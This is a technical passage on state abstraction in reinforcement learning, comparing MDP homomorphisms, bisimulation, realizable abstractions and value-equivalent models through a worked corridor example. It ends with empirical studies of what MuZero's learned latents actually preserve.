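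The best values match only because each $g_s$ reaches every action available in the merged state. The grouping by side fails this condition because no action at position 2 corresponds to "enter the centre". That action appears to be worth 9 anywhere on the right, but the true value of position 2 is 8.1, and a policy that chooses "enter the centre" cannot be lifted there.

Merged states therefore always have equal optimal values. In the corridor, grouping states by distance gives the same groups as grouping them by optimal value, but in general equal values aren't enough to justify merging states. Ravindran warns, following Givan and colleagues, that two systems can have the same optimal values but unrelated optimal policies.

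The theorem shows that an abstraction of this kind is sufficient for good control. The converse, that an agent that controls its environment well must have such an abstraction, is false. The optimal regulator in the corridor steers perfectly using only the side, which is not a homomorphism. Conant and Ashby's theorem does assume good control, but it proves only relation (8), which is far weaker than the homomorphism the first theorem assumes. Combining the two theorems therefore doesn't show that a good regulator contains a homomorphic image of its environment.

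In the corridor, the map to distance is easy to compute and doesn't require the agent to know how its actions work, but this isn't true of every homomorphism. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) studies agents that receive each observation several steps late. Such an agent can choose well if it treats the last observed state and all its actions since then as one large state. In the corridor without the lamp, a delay of two steps gives $5 \times 3^2 = 45$ large states. Lee and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, merging all large states that imply the same present state gives a homomorphism. The 45 states become five, one for each position, and merging mirror images leaves three. To compute this map, an agent has to work out where its last two commands have taken the cart, so here an encoder that preserves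 transitions must itself reflect how the actions work.

### Approximate homomorphisms

Small asymmetries break a homomorphism, as small differences in probability break a bisimulation. Suppose the cart's wheels slip once in a hundred attempts to move right and never when it moves left. Positions 1 and −1 can then no longer merge. Ravindran and Barto average over the merged pairs instead, so that "toward" succeeds with probability 0.995. They bound the value an agent can lose in any state by lifting the optimal policy of the averaged system:

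$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(K_r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta\,\frac{K_p}{2}\right).$$

Here $K_r$ is the largest error in a reward, $K_p$ is the largest total error in the chances of entering the groups, and $\delta$ is the range of the abstract rewards. With the slipping wheels, $K_r = 0$, $K_p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 1$, so the bound is 0.9. The actual loss is 0, because moving towards the centre is still best from every position. As Ravindran and Barto point out, an optimal policy depends only on which action has the highest value, so it can remain optimal despite errors in the values.

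They also concede that an approximate homomorphism exists from any decision process to any other. The claim that an agent's latent is an approximate homomorphism of its environment is therefore as empty as relation (8) unless it specifies the sizes of $K_r$ and $K_p$.

### Near-optimal control without a homomorphism

*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, December 2025) showed that an abstraction can support near-optimal control without matching the real system step by step. Each abstract action stands for a policy that the agent follows until it leaves its current group of states. For each group, the paper compares the abstraction with the real system on the reward that the agent collects before leaving and its chance of moving to each other group, discounted for the time it takes.

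An abstraction is realizable if, for every abstract action, some real policy does at least as well as the abstract system predicts, within tolerances $\alpha$ for rewards and $\beta$ for movements between groups. The policy must do so from every state in which the agent can enter the group. An abstraction that predicts no rewards and no movement would pass this test trivially. Cipollone and colleagues therefore also require the abstraction to be admissible, which means that some abstract action must predict at least as much as any real policy inside the group can achieve. If an abstraction meets both conditions, carrying out its optimal policy loses at most

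$$\frac{\alpha(1-\bar\gamma) + \beta\,|\bar S|}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\bar\gamma)},$$

where $|\bar S|$ is the number of abstract states and $\bar\gamma$ is the abstract system's discount factor, which may be smaller than $\gamma$. Every MDP homomorphism meets both conditions with $\alpha = \beta = 0$.

Their counterexample to the converse has three states and one action. The process starts in the first state, moves to the second and then to the third, and stays there, earning 1 in every step. The abstraction merges the first two states. No homomorphism or bisimulation can merge them, because the second state always leads to the third in one step and the first never does. In the abstract system, the merged state leads to the third with probability $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ and otherwise to itself. The discounted chance of reaching the third state is then

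$$\gamma \cdot \frac{\gamma/(1+\gamma)}{1 - \gamma/(1+\gamma)} = \gamma^2,$$

which is what it should be for a process that arrives after exactly two steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the abstract system gives the correct starting value of 8.1, although it predicts a 47% chance of arriving after one step, when the real chance is zero. It also gives the wrong value for the second state, which is worth 9. But the process never enters the group there, so the definition doesn't test it.

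Cipollone and colleagues describe homomorphisms and bisimulations as equally expressive, but the theorem they cite, by Ravindran, covers only homomorphisms that leave actions unchanged. A homomorphism that renames actions can reduce the corridor to three states, while bisimulation needs five. Redefining bisimulation to compare state-action pairs, as Ravindran suggests, removes this difference. The counterexample has only one action, so renaming changes nothing and the counterexample applies to both notions.

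The example also has only one action, so it proves that the definitions differ but not that the difference matters for an agent with choices. The corridor shows that it can matter. Cipollone and colleagues allow abstract transitions to depend on the previous group as well as the present one. Suppose the cart always starts at −2 or 2, and group the positions by side. A cart enters the right side at position 2 when the process starts and at position 1 when it comes from the centre. Reaching the centre takes two steps from position 2 and one step from position 1. The abstract system records where the cart came from, so it can predict both times exactly. The grouping by side then meets both conditions with zero tolerances, so the optimal regulator's partition can support exact planning even though it is not a homomorphism.

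If the cart may start at any position, a cart that begins on the right side may be at position 1 or 2, and no single prediction fits both. The discounted chance of reaching the centre is 0.9 from position 1 and 0.81 from position 2, which requires a tolerance $\beta$ of 0.009. The guarantee then allows a loss of at least 27, although no value in the corridor exceeds 10. Driving every cart towards the centre is still optimal, but the guarantee is too loose to show it.

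## Value-equivalent models: agreeing on values without matching transitions

Bisimulation quotients and MDP homomorphisms begin with a map that groups a system's states. Value equivalence begins with two models in the planner's sense, each a table of rewards and transition probabilities, that have the same states and the same actions. To compare the models $(r,p)$ and $(\tilde r,\tilde p)$, Grimm and colleagues first choose some policies, which form the set $\Pi$, and some functions on the states, which form the set $\mathcal V$. Let $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ stand for the first model's Bellman operator and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ for the second's. The models are value equivalent for this choice if

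$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \qquad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal V.$$

A Bellman update uses the transition probabilities only to average $v$ over the possible next states. Two models that predict different next states can therefore give the same update, as long as the average of $v$ is the same under both.

Value equivalence differs in type from the other relations because it compares two whole tables and assigns nothing to individual states. Each table satisfies relation (8) only trivially, as a constant rule does. A bisimulation quotient assigns a group to each state of the system, so we can ask whether relation (8) holds between the state and the group. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction in *Proper Value Equivalence*, writing that bisimulation concerns learning representations, while their own notion concerns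 learning models once a state representation is available.

A designer can group states through the choice of functions. Suppose $\mathcal V$ contains every function that is constant on each group, $\Pi$ contains every policy, and both models have the true rewards. Value equivalence then requires the two models to give the same chance of entering each group, from every state and under every action. It doesn't require two states in one group to have the same chances. If the groups in the corridor are left, centre and right, the command "left" in the model must move a cart from position 1 to the centre and keep a cart from position 2 on the right. This grouping isn't allowed under bisimulation, but it is under value equivalence, where the model has a separate entry for each state.

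### From every transition rule to a single one

Adding a policy to $\Pi$ or a function to $\mathcal V$ can only remove models from the class that is value equivalent to the environment, and the true model always remains. If the two sets contain every policy and every function, the true model is the only one left. Under the policy that always chooses action $a$, the update at $s$ with $v = 0$ everywhere is $r(s,a)$, so the model's rewards must match the environment's. With $v = 1$ at one state $s'$ and 0 elsewhere, the update is $r(s,a) + \gamma\,p(s' \mid s,a)$, so the transition probabilities must match too.

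Far fewer functions are enough. Because averages are linear, two models that agree on $v_1$ and $v_2$ also agree on any linear combination of them, provided the models have the same rewards or the weights add up to 1. Grimm and colleagues state the result without this condition, but it is needed. For example, suppose a model of the corridor has "left" at position 1 leave the cart where it is but earn 0.9. For the optimal value function $v^*$, the model's update is $0.9 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9$, the same as the true $0.9 \times 10$. For $2v^*$, the model gives $0.9 + 0.9 \times 18 = 17.1$, but the true update is 18.

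The slip doesn't affect their main count, which assumes that the rewards are known. They measure the size of a class by its dimension, meaning how many numbers one needs to pick out a member. Suppose $\Pi$ contains $m$ policies, none of which is a mixture of the others even if the weights may vary from state to state, and $\mathcal V$ contains $k$ linearly independent functions. The dimension of the class is then at most

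$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big).$$

In the corridor, a transition rule gives ten probabilities for each of the 30 state-action pairs. Each set of ten adds up to 1, so nine are free, and the unrestricted dimension is $30 \times 9 = 270$. With the three policies "always left", "always stay" and "always right", $m = 3$, and the bound is 270 for one function, 240 for two and 0 for ten. Each new function lowers the bound by 30 because it constrains every action in every state. With only one policy, the bound is still 200 for ten functions, because nothing constrains the actions that the policy never takes.

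The figure of 270 for one function means that a single function may rule out nothing. A constant function rules out nothing because its average over the next states is the same whatever the probabilities are. So with known rewards, every transition rule is value equivalent to the corridor, including one that sends the cart to position 2 after every command. Value equivalence is then as uninformative as relation (8) is for a constant.

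Every non-constant function rules out some models. Constant functions rule out none, so adding one to a set that lacks one loses no models, and this lowers the bound on the dimension for a single non-constant function to 240. The true dimension for $v^*$ is only 138. For instance, when the cart really moves to the centre, the average value of the next state is 10. Only the centre has a value that high, so the model must also put all the probability on the centre.

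A planner needs the model to agree with the environment on every function that turns up during planning. Agreement on constants alone is not enough, because the first update from a guess of 0 gives the reward function, which is not constant. But value iteration from 0 in the corridor never produces a function that depends on the lamp. So let $\mathcal V$ consist of the functions that ignore the lamp, which are all linear combinations of five functions, one for each position. A model in this class must move the cart correctly. It can differ from the true model only in the chance, for each state-action pair, that the lamp is on next, so the class has 30 dimensions. Value iteration from 0 goes through the same guesses with every model in the class as with the true one. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that planning with a value-equivalent model gives the correct solution if updates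 never lead out of the span of $\mathcal V$. (They require this of every policy's updates, though their proof uses only the optimality operator.) In this case value equivalence discards the same information as the bisimulation quotient, without merging any states.

The principle matters in practice when an agent can't represent the true model and has to choose which errors to make. In an example from Grimm and colleagues, an agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it arrives in state 1. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, so the agent only has to stay in state 1 as often as it can. From state 1, action $a$ leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and action $b$ with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so $a$ is better. Suppose the agent can represent only rules that give states 1 and 3 equal probability. The rule that makes the observed transitions most likely gives 0.3,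 0.4 and 0.3 for $a$ and the correct probabilities for $b$, so the agent wrongly prefers $b$. If the agent instead fits only the chance of arriving in state 1, it gets 0.5, 0 and 0.5 for $a$ and chooses correctly. Yet under this model $a$ leads to state 3 half the time and never to state 2, although it actually leads to state 2 with probability 0.4 and never to state 3.

### Agreement on value functions alone

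The 2021 paper removes the need to choose functions. One can ask two models to agree after $k$ updates in a row instead of after one. Since repeated updates converge on the policy's value function, only value functions matter in the limit. Two models are proper value equivalent with respect to $\Pi$ if

$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \qquad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

One can test this by applying $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ once to $v_\pi$. The only function that $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ leaves unchanged is $\tilde v_\pi$, so the condition holds exactly when $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v_\pi = v_\pi$.

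Matching the true values of a single policy is a weak requirement. Grimm and colleagues describe a ring of states, each leading to the next, and a "false ring" in which each state leads only to itself and gives a constant reward chosen to produce the correct total. The same construction works for the optimal policy in the corridor. In the false model the cart never moves, and the corridor's optimal action gives rewards of 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0.9 and 0.81 at the five positions. Multiplying these by $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ gives the true values. But if the other actions in this model give a reward of 2, a planner will choose them over the optimal policy, because they appear to have a value of 20.

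If a model is proper value equivalent with respect to all deterministic policies, then any policy that is optimal in the model is optimal in the environment. Suppose a deterministic policy $\tilde\pi$ is optimal in the model but not in the environment. Then some deterministic optimal policy $\pi^*$ has a higher value than $\tilde\pi$ in at least one state of the environment. The model assigns both policies their true values, so $\pi^*$ also has a higher value in the model, which contradicts the assumption. The set doesn't need to include stochastic policies, and Grimm and colleagues give a three-state example in which a model has the right values for every deterministic policy but not for every stochastic one.

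Unlike ordinary value equivalence, proper value equivalence can allow many models even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. In a corridor where no state gives a reward, every policy has value 0, so any transition rule combined with zero rewards is a properly value-equivalent model. The corresponding bisimulation quotient has a single state.

More usefully, the proper kind can ignore irrelevant features. Suppose a state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on $x$. Grimm and colleagues prove that the proper class is then strictly larger than the class defined by $\Pi$ and all functions. For each possible setting of $y$, they build a model that changes $x$ as the environment does but always moves $y$ to that setting. In the corridor, one such model turns the lamp on after every step, which leaves the values of all policies that ignore the lamp unchanged.

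The condition on $\Pi$ matters because a policy can make a lamp relevant by depending on it. Suppose an agent heads for the centre but waits at position −1 while the lamp is off. With the lamp off, position −1 is worth $v = 0.9\,(0.5 \times 9 + 0.5\,v)$, or about 7.36, in the environment. In the model the lamp is certain to come on next, so the same state is worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. The model is therefore not proper value equivalent with respect to all deterministic policies, and the guarantee as stated doesn't cover it, even though planning with it gives an optimal policy. The proof needs less than the theorem assumes, because it compares only two policies, one that is optimal in the environment and the one that the planner gets from the model. If $\Pi$ contains both, the guarantee holds, and in the corridor both can be policies that ignore the lamp.

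### The mirrored corridor

A model can produce optimal behaviour even though nearly all its transitions are wrong. Let the mirrored corridor have the true rewards and the true lamp, but let every action take the cart to the mirror image of its real destination:

| Starting position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, in truth | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, in the model | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
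| Stay, in truth | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stay, in the model | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Right, in truth | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Right, in the model | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

The optimal value function gives mirror images the same value. Every action in the model therefore leads to a next state with the same value as the true next state, and $\mathcal T_\pi v^* = \tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v^*$ for every policy $\pi$. So $v^*$ is also the optimal value function of the model, and each action has the same value in the model as in the true environment. A planner that uses the mirrored corridor finds the correct command for all ten states.

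Other policies can still have different values in the two corridors. If a cart starts at −2 and the agent always chooses "right", the real cart passes through the centre after two steps, which is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. In the model, the cart jumps back and forth between −2 and 1 forever, so the policy is worth 0. The mirrored corridor is therefore value equivalent to the real one with respect to all policies and the single function $v^*$, but it isn't proper value equivalent with respect to all policies.

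Whether the error does harm depends on how the agent uses its plan. In the model, the best plan from −2 is "right", which leads to 1, then "left", which leads to the centre, then "stay". An agent that looks at the cart after each move carries out only the first command of this plan. It finds the cart at −1 instead of 1, plans again, chooses "right" and reaches the centre. An agent that carries out the whole plan without looking moves the cart from −2 to −1, back to −2, and leaves it there. It earns nothing, although the model predicts a value of 8.1 for this plan.

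The mirrored corridor keeps some of the real structure. If we group positions by their distance from the centre and rename the actions "toward", "stay" and "away", both corridors become the same three-state system, so they share a homomorphic image. But agreement on $v^*$ doesn't require even this. In another model, moving left from position 2 could take the cart to the centre with probability $9/19$ and leave it at the wall otherwise. The average value of the destination is $\tfrac{9}{19} \times 10 + \tfrac{10}{19} \times 8.1 = 9$, which is the correct value. In the real corridor, no action has any chance of taking a cart from distance 2 to the centre in one step, so renaming actions can't make this model match it.

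### MuZero's encoder and its imagined latents

Value equivalence takes the states as given, but an agent that plays from camera images has to construct them. MuZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learns an encoder and a model together. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

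$$z^0 = \phi(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (\hat r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\hat\pi^k, \hat v^k) = f(z^k).$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder. (They write it as $h$, which could be confused with the mapping in relation (8).) The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent and an imagined action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent and returns a predicted policy and value. All three are neural networks, and $g$ always gives the same next latent for the same input.

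To choose a move, MuZero encodes its observations and then searches through predicted futures. Each simulation follows a promising branch of the search tree, extends it by one step with $g$, evaluates the new latent with $f$, and updates the estimates along the branch with the result. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari video game, MuZero makes one real move and starts again from the new observation. It has no access to the rules within the search, so it can try illegal moves and continue past the end of a game.

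Schrittwieser and colleagues train the three functions together on stretches of real play. They encode the observations at time $t$, apply $g$ to the next $K = 5$ actions that the agent really took, and compare the predictions with what happened:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, \ell^r(u_{t+k}, \hat r^k) + \ell^v(G_{t+k}, \hat v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat\pi^k) \Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

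The three losses measure errors in the reward, value and policy. $u$ is the observed reward, and $\pi$ is the policy the search recommended at that point. In Atari, the value target $G$ is the discounted reward over the next ten steps plus the search's discounted value estimate after those steps. In board games, $G$ is the final result, and the formula has no reward term. The last term discourages large network parameters $\theta$.

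The encoder provides the map that value equivalence lacks. If the observation reveals the full state, relation (8) holds for any fixed encoder, even an untrained one. But MuZero's encoder takes histories as input: the last eight positions in Go and shogi, the last 100 in chess, and the last 32 frames and actions in Atari. Two different histories can end in the same state and give different latents, so here relation (8) holds only if the recent past counts as part of the system's state, as Conant and Ashby suggested for regulators with memory.

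Transition preservation is a condition on $g$ as well as $\phi$. Let $\tau(z,a)$ be the next latent that $g$ returns. If action $a$ really takes the system from $s$ to $s'$, one can compare the imagined latent with the encoding of the real next state in two ways:

$$\tau(\phi(s),a) = \phi(s') \qquad\text{or only}\qquad \hat v\big(\tau(\phi(s),a)\big) = \hat v\big(\phi(s')\big).$$

The equation on the left requires that imagining a step give the same latent as taking it and encoding the result. The equation on the right requires only that the two latents have the same predicted value. MuZero's loss contains no term that compares the two latents directly. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that nothing requires the hidden state to match the environment's "unknown, true state".

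But the loss requires more than agreement on values. Suppose MuZero's encoder encoded the cart's position and its dynamics function were the mirrored corridor. After the action "right" from −2, the model would predict the latent for position 1, which has the correct value but "left" as its predicted policy. The real cart would be at −1, where the search recommends "right", so the policy term would register an error after one step. Grimm and colleagues (2020) accordingly include the policy's components among the functions on which MuZero's model must agree with the environment.

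Their guarantee of optimal planning doesn't extend to MuZero. The 2021 paper proves that a small MuZero loss implies a small error in proper value equivalence, but only for a simplified version of the algorithm and for a single policy, the one the agent follows while gathering data. The proof also assumes that errors in the value estimate are not concentrated in a few rarely visited states. The false corridor in which nothing moves shows how little agreement on one policy's values can establish. Grimm and colleagues responded by adding a loss for the values of past policies.

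### When exact reward prediction fixes the transitions

Predicting rewards alone forces the latents to preserve transitions in one case, when the system is deterministic and the predictions are exact for every sequence of actions, not just the sequences a good policy would choose.

Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the state that follows $s$ after action $a$. For a sequence of actions $w$, let $F_s(w)$ be the reward that the system really gives for the last action in $w$ when the agent starts in $s$. Let $\hat F_z(w)$ be the reward that the model predicts for that action when it starts from latent $z$. Exact prediction means that $\hat F_{\phi(s)}(w) = F_s(w)$ for every state and every sequence. Now imagine one action $a$ from $\phi(s)$ and consider what the resulting latent predicts for any further sequence $w$. Writing $aw$ for $a$ followed by $w$, we get

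$$\hat F_{\tau(\phi(s),a)}(w) = \hat F_{\phi(s)}(aw) = F_s(aw) = F_{\delta(s,a)}(w) = \hat F_{\phi(\delta(s,a))}(w).$$

The first and third steps hold because carrying out $aw$ is the same as carrying out $a$ and then $w$, in the model and in the system respectively. The other two steps use exact prediction. So the imagined latent and the encoding of the real next state predict the same rewards for every future action sequence $w$.

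The imagined latent and the encoding of the real next state may still differ. Suppose each latent holds the cart's position and a counter. The encoder sets the counter to 0, and the dynamics function raises it by one with each imagined step. After one imagined "left" from position 2, the latent is (1, 1), but the encoding of the real next state is (1, 0). The reward predictions don't depend on the counter, and they are all correct.

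We can remove such differences by merging any two latents that predict the same rewards for every sequence. The merged latents form their own system, because two latents with the same predictions still agree after the same action. By the equation above, acting and then encoding and merging the new state gives the same result as encoding and merging the original state and then acting in the merged system. The map from states to merged latents therefore preserves both transitions and rewards.

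This map is the bisimulation quotient. It groups two states $s$ and $t$ together exactly when $F_s = F_t$, and the grouping is a bisimulation because the map preserves transitions and rewards. No bisimulation can merge more states, because any two states that share a group in a bisimulation of a deterministic system have $F_s = F_t$. They earn equal rewards now, and each action leads them to a common group, where they again earn equal rewards, and so on along every action sequence.

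In the corridor without the lamp, sequences of three actions are enough to distinguish the five positions. One action shows whether the cart is at the centre, two show whether it is at −1 or 1, and three distinguish −2 from 2. These correspond to the three rounds of splitting in partition refinement. Adding the lamp doesn't change the argument, even though it flips at random, because it never affects a reward. The mirrored corridor fails the test at the third action. Starting from −2, the last action of "right, right, stay" earns 1 in the real corridor and 0 in the model.

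So reward prediction can produce a homomorphism without a transition term in the loss. But MuZero's training only partly meets the conditions. It checks predictions only five actions ahead, and in a corridor that runs from −7 to 7, a cart at distance 5 or more can't collect a reward within five actions. The reward terms therefore don't distinguish the six outermost positions, so the value and policy terms would have to distinguish them. For board games, the loss has no reward term.

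### Random transitions and untried actions

With random transitions, the argument fails at the third step, because there is no longer a single next state $\delta(s,a)$. The model can at best predict average rewards, and averages can hide differences that matter. Suppose state $x$ leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In one room, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives 0. In the other room, the rewards are swapped. The agent can see which room it is in. State $y$ always leads to a third room, where both doors give a reward of one half. After opening a door, the agent receives no further reward.

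For any sequence of actions fixed in advance, the average reward from $x$ is the same as from $y$. An encoder that gives $x$ and $y$ the same latent can therefore predict all of these averages exactly. But the two states have different optimal values, so they are not bisimilar. The agent can get 0.9 from $x$ by looking at the room and choosing the door that gives the reward, but only 0.45 from $y$.

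MuZero's value term would separate $x$ from $y$, but it wouldn't make the imagined transitions correct. The dynamics function has to give one latent for the step after $x$, although the agent may find itself in either of two rooms. A competent agent also opens each door only when that door earns 1, so both actions earn 1 whenever they appear in the training data. MuZero would therefore learn to imagine a room that doesn't exist, in which both doors earn 1. An agent that chose its door in advance would actually earn 1 only half the time.

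Letting the dynamics function make random predictions causes a different problem. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a loss like MuZero's can then be lower for a wrong model than for the true one. The loss compares the value of one sampled prediction with the value of one observed outcome. On average, it equals the squared difference between the two mean values, plus the variance of the real outcomes, plus the variance of the model's predictions. Training can reduce the last term by making the model less random than the world.

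An example is the corridor where the agent earns 1 whenever the lamp is on, wherever the cart is. A state is worth 5.5 with the lamp on and 4.5 with it off. The true model predicts each setting half the time, so the values of the real and predicted states each have a variance of 0.25, and the average loss is the sum, 0.5. A deterministic model that always predicts a latent worth 5 has a loss of 0.25, although this latent corresponds to neither setting of the lamp. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing several samples from the model and subtracting an estimate of their variance. They also prove that a deterministic model can be enough for value equivalence over a single step, even in a random environment. The model that always predicts the latent worth 5 is enough here because it gives the correct average value for the next step.

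A model can also fail to predict correctly for every action sequence in a deterministic system. If the data come only from an agent that heads straight for the centre and stays there, the dynamics function can ignore its action input and move the imagined cart one step closer to the centre each time. All its predictions of rewards, values and policies on these data are correct, and the encoder can keep all five positions apart, as the bisimulation quotient does. But the model wrongly predicts that "right" leads from position 1 to the centre, because the agent never tried that move there. MuZero reduces this risk by sometimes choosing moves that its search rates lower. The derivation still applies only to action sequences for which the predictions are correct.

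## What trained value-equivalent latents preserve

In a deterministic system, exact reward prediction would force MuZero's latents to preserve transitions, but trained networks predict only approximately. Even an untrained encoder can satisfy relation (8), so there is little need to test it. Since 2020, researchers have instead tested trained networks for two stronger properties: whether imagined transitions match real ones, and for which policies a model gives the right values.

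### Models with too little capacity

In 2020, Grimm and colleagues compared two ways of fitting a transition model too small to be exact. They gathered data by choosing actions at random and fitted the rewards the same way for both models. They fitted one transition model by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible, and the other by minimising errors in Bellman updates. They then planned with each model and ran the resulting policy in the real environment.

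They limited a model's capacity by limiting the rank of its transition matrix. A model of rank $k$ has $k$ basic lists of next-state probabilities, and the list for every state must be a combination of these. In the corridor, the true rule for "stay" has rank 5, because the cart can end up in five positions. Value equivalence for the optimal value function $v^*$ needs only rank 2. One list sends the cart to the centre, worth 10, and the other sends it to position 2, at the right-hand wall, worth 8.1. Mixing the two in the right proportions gives any average value in between, so a planner finds the correct command in every state, even though the cart in this model can jump only to those two positions.

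When $\mathcal V$ contained the value functions of randomly generated policies, the value-equivalent models led to better policies in every comparison on a four-room grid world and on catch, a game of catching a falling ball. The advantage was greater when the rank limit was tight. Value-equivalent models also did better in most comparisons on catch and cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) when $\mathcal V$ contained functions the agent could represent. Each result averages 30 runs. The experiments support the claim that preserving selected values can matter more for control than fitting transitions. They didn't test an encoder, since the states were given, and Grimm and colleagues left open whether value equivalence would also produce suitable state representations.

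When Grimm and colleagues added their loss for past policies' values to MuZero in 2021, they reported a "small but significant improvement" on Atari games. A higher score doesn't show that the model had become properly value equivalent. One of their bounds explains why even a low training loss may not show it. A learner has only an estimate $v$ of a policy's value function $v_\pi$, so it compares $k$ updates of $v$ in the model with $n$ real updates:

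$$\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^k v_\pi \rVert_\infty \;\le\; (\gamma^k + \gamma^n)\,\lVert v_\pi - v \rVert_\infty + \lVert \mathcal T_\pi^n v - \tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^k v \rVert_\infty .$$

Each term is the largest difference over all states. Training can reduce the last term to 0, but with a discount factor of 0.997 and $k = n = 5$, the model's error on the policy's true values could still be 1.97 times the error in the estimate.

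### Values of unfamiliar policies

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero as learning an "abstract, value-equivalent model", which is a fair description of the training objective. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how far trained agents achieve this objective on three deterministic tasks with fully visible states. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (a spacecraft-landing task) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

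For each state and each sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the discounted rewards that the environment gives with those that the model predicts:

$$\Big|\, \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat r_{t+k} \,\Big|.$$

To evaluate a policy, they averaged the difference over the sequences the policy would produce. This measures agreement after $h$ Bellman updates of the function that is 0 everywhere. Proper value equivalence doesn't require that agreement. The false corridor in which nothing moves gives a reward of 0.81 immediately at position −2, so its error is 0.81 at $h = 1$ even though its values for the optimal policy are exact. The test is still fair to MuZero because its loss for these tasks includes the individual rewards. If the error were 0 for every state and every sequence of every length, the model would predict rewards exactly.

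The trained models fell short of this even for the policy that was collecting their data. Their errors were close to 0 over short horizons and kept growing up to the longest horizons tested, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The imagined sequences used in training had the same lengths.

He and colleagues then tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other tasks. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also gave badly wrong values for the policies the same agents learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because policies differ little in reward over five steps.

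To test whether these errors limit planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network in MuZero's search with random sequences of imagined actions, and the learned policy that guides the search with a uniform one. This unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with the true rules. When the learned policy guided the search, planning improved on that policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the guided search also kept to action sequences on which the model was more accurate. Search depth may explain part of the failure, because the Lunar Lander search could look 128 steps ahead with a model trained on ten. He and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for agents trained with additional losses.

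MuZero nevertheless plays several games at a superhuman level. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024) attributes this partly to averaging, since the search rates a move by the mean value of the latents that follow it. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 imagined steps had much smaller errors than single values, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed bounded. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku (five in a row), but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search used thousands of simulations. Good play is therefore weak evidence that the value of each imagined latent is right.

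### Imagined and encoded latents

A separate question is whether the latents preserve transitions. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) examined this on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the agents they plotted, the encoder turned the car's position and velocity into a latent of four numbers. Before training, all states had nearly the same latent. After training, the latents formed a curved and stretched copy of the state space, although the loss did not include position or velocity. States with similar positions and velocities had distant latents if many moves separated them. The latents may therefore reflect the car's dynamics, but an encoder that separated states by value would produce much the same pattern, because MountainCar states within easy reach of each other also have similar values.

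De Vries and colleagues then plotted a successful run as two paths. One consisted of the encodings of the states the car passed through. The other started from the first encoding and applied the dynamics function to the same actions. The paths lay in different regions, a result that recurred across experiments. The plots were three-dimensional projections, which can hide differences, but any difference they show also exists in the full latent space. The stricter matching condition, $\tau(\phi(s),a) = \phi(s')$, therefore failed.

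The mismatch might be harmless, like the step counter's, and disappear once one merges latents with equal predictions. Another test gives this some support. De Vries and colleagues let agents see the real state only at intervals and act on imagined latents in between. With one observation every ten steps, all versions of MuZero still solved MountainCar, although they had trained on only three imagined steps. But this test had a single repetition, and acting well for ten steps requires accurate predictions only for the actions a good policy takes.

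De Vries and colleagues trained the missing condition directly by penalizing the squared distance between imagined and encoded latents. The penalty brought the two paths closer together and sped up learning on MountainCar, where rewards are rare, but all versions reached the same final performance. On CartPole, where rewards are frequent, the penalty gave no clear benefit.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, used a similar penalty, which they called a consistency loss, in EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns from little play. They argued that rewards, values and policies provide too little information to train the dynamics function, whereas the encoding of the next observation provides hundreds of numbers to match. In outline, the loss is

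$$\ell^c = \sum_{k=1}^{5} D\big(\, q(\rho(z^k)),\; \rho(\phi(o_{t+k})) \,\big),$$

where $z^k$ is the latent after $k$ imagined steps and $D$ measures how far apart two vectors are. The networks $\rho$ and $q$ transform the latents before the comparison. The loss therefore doesn't penalise differences that $\rho$ removes, and it covers only the actions that the agent really took.

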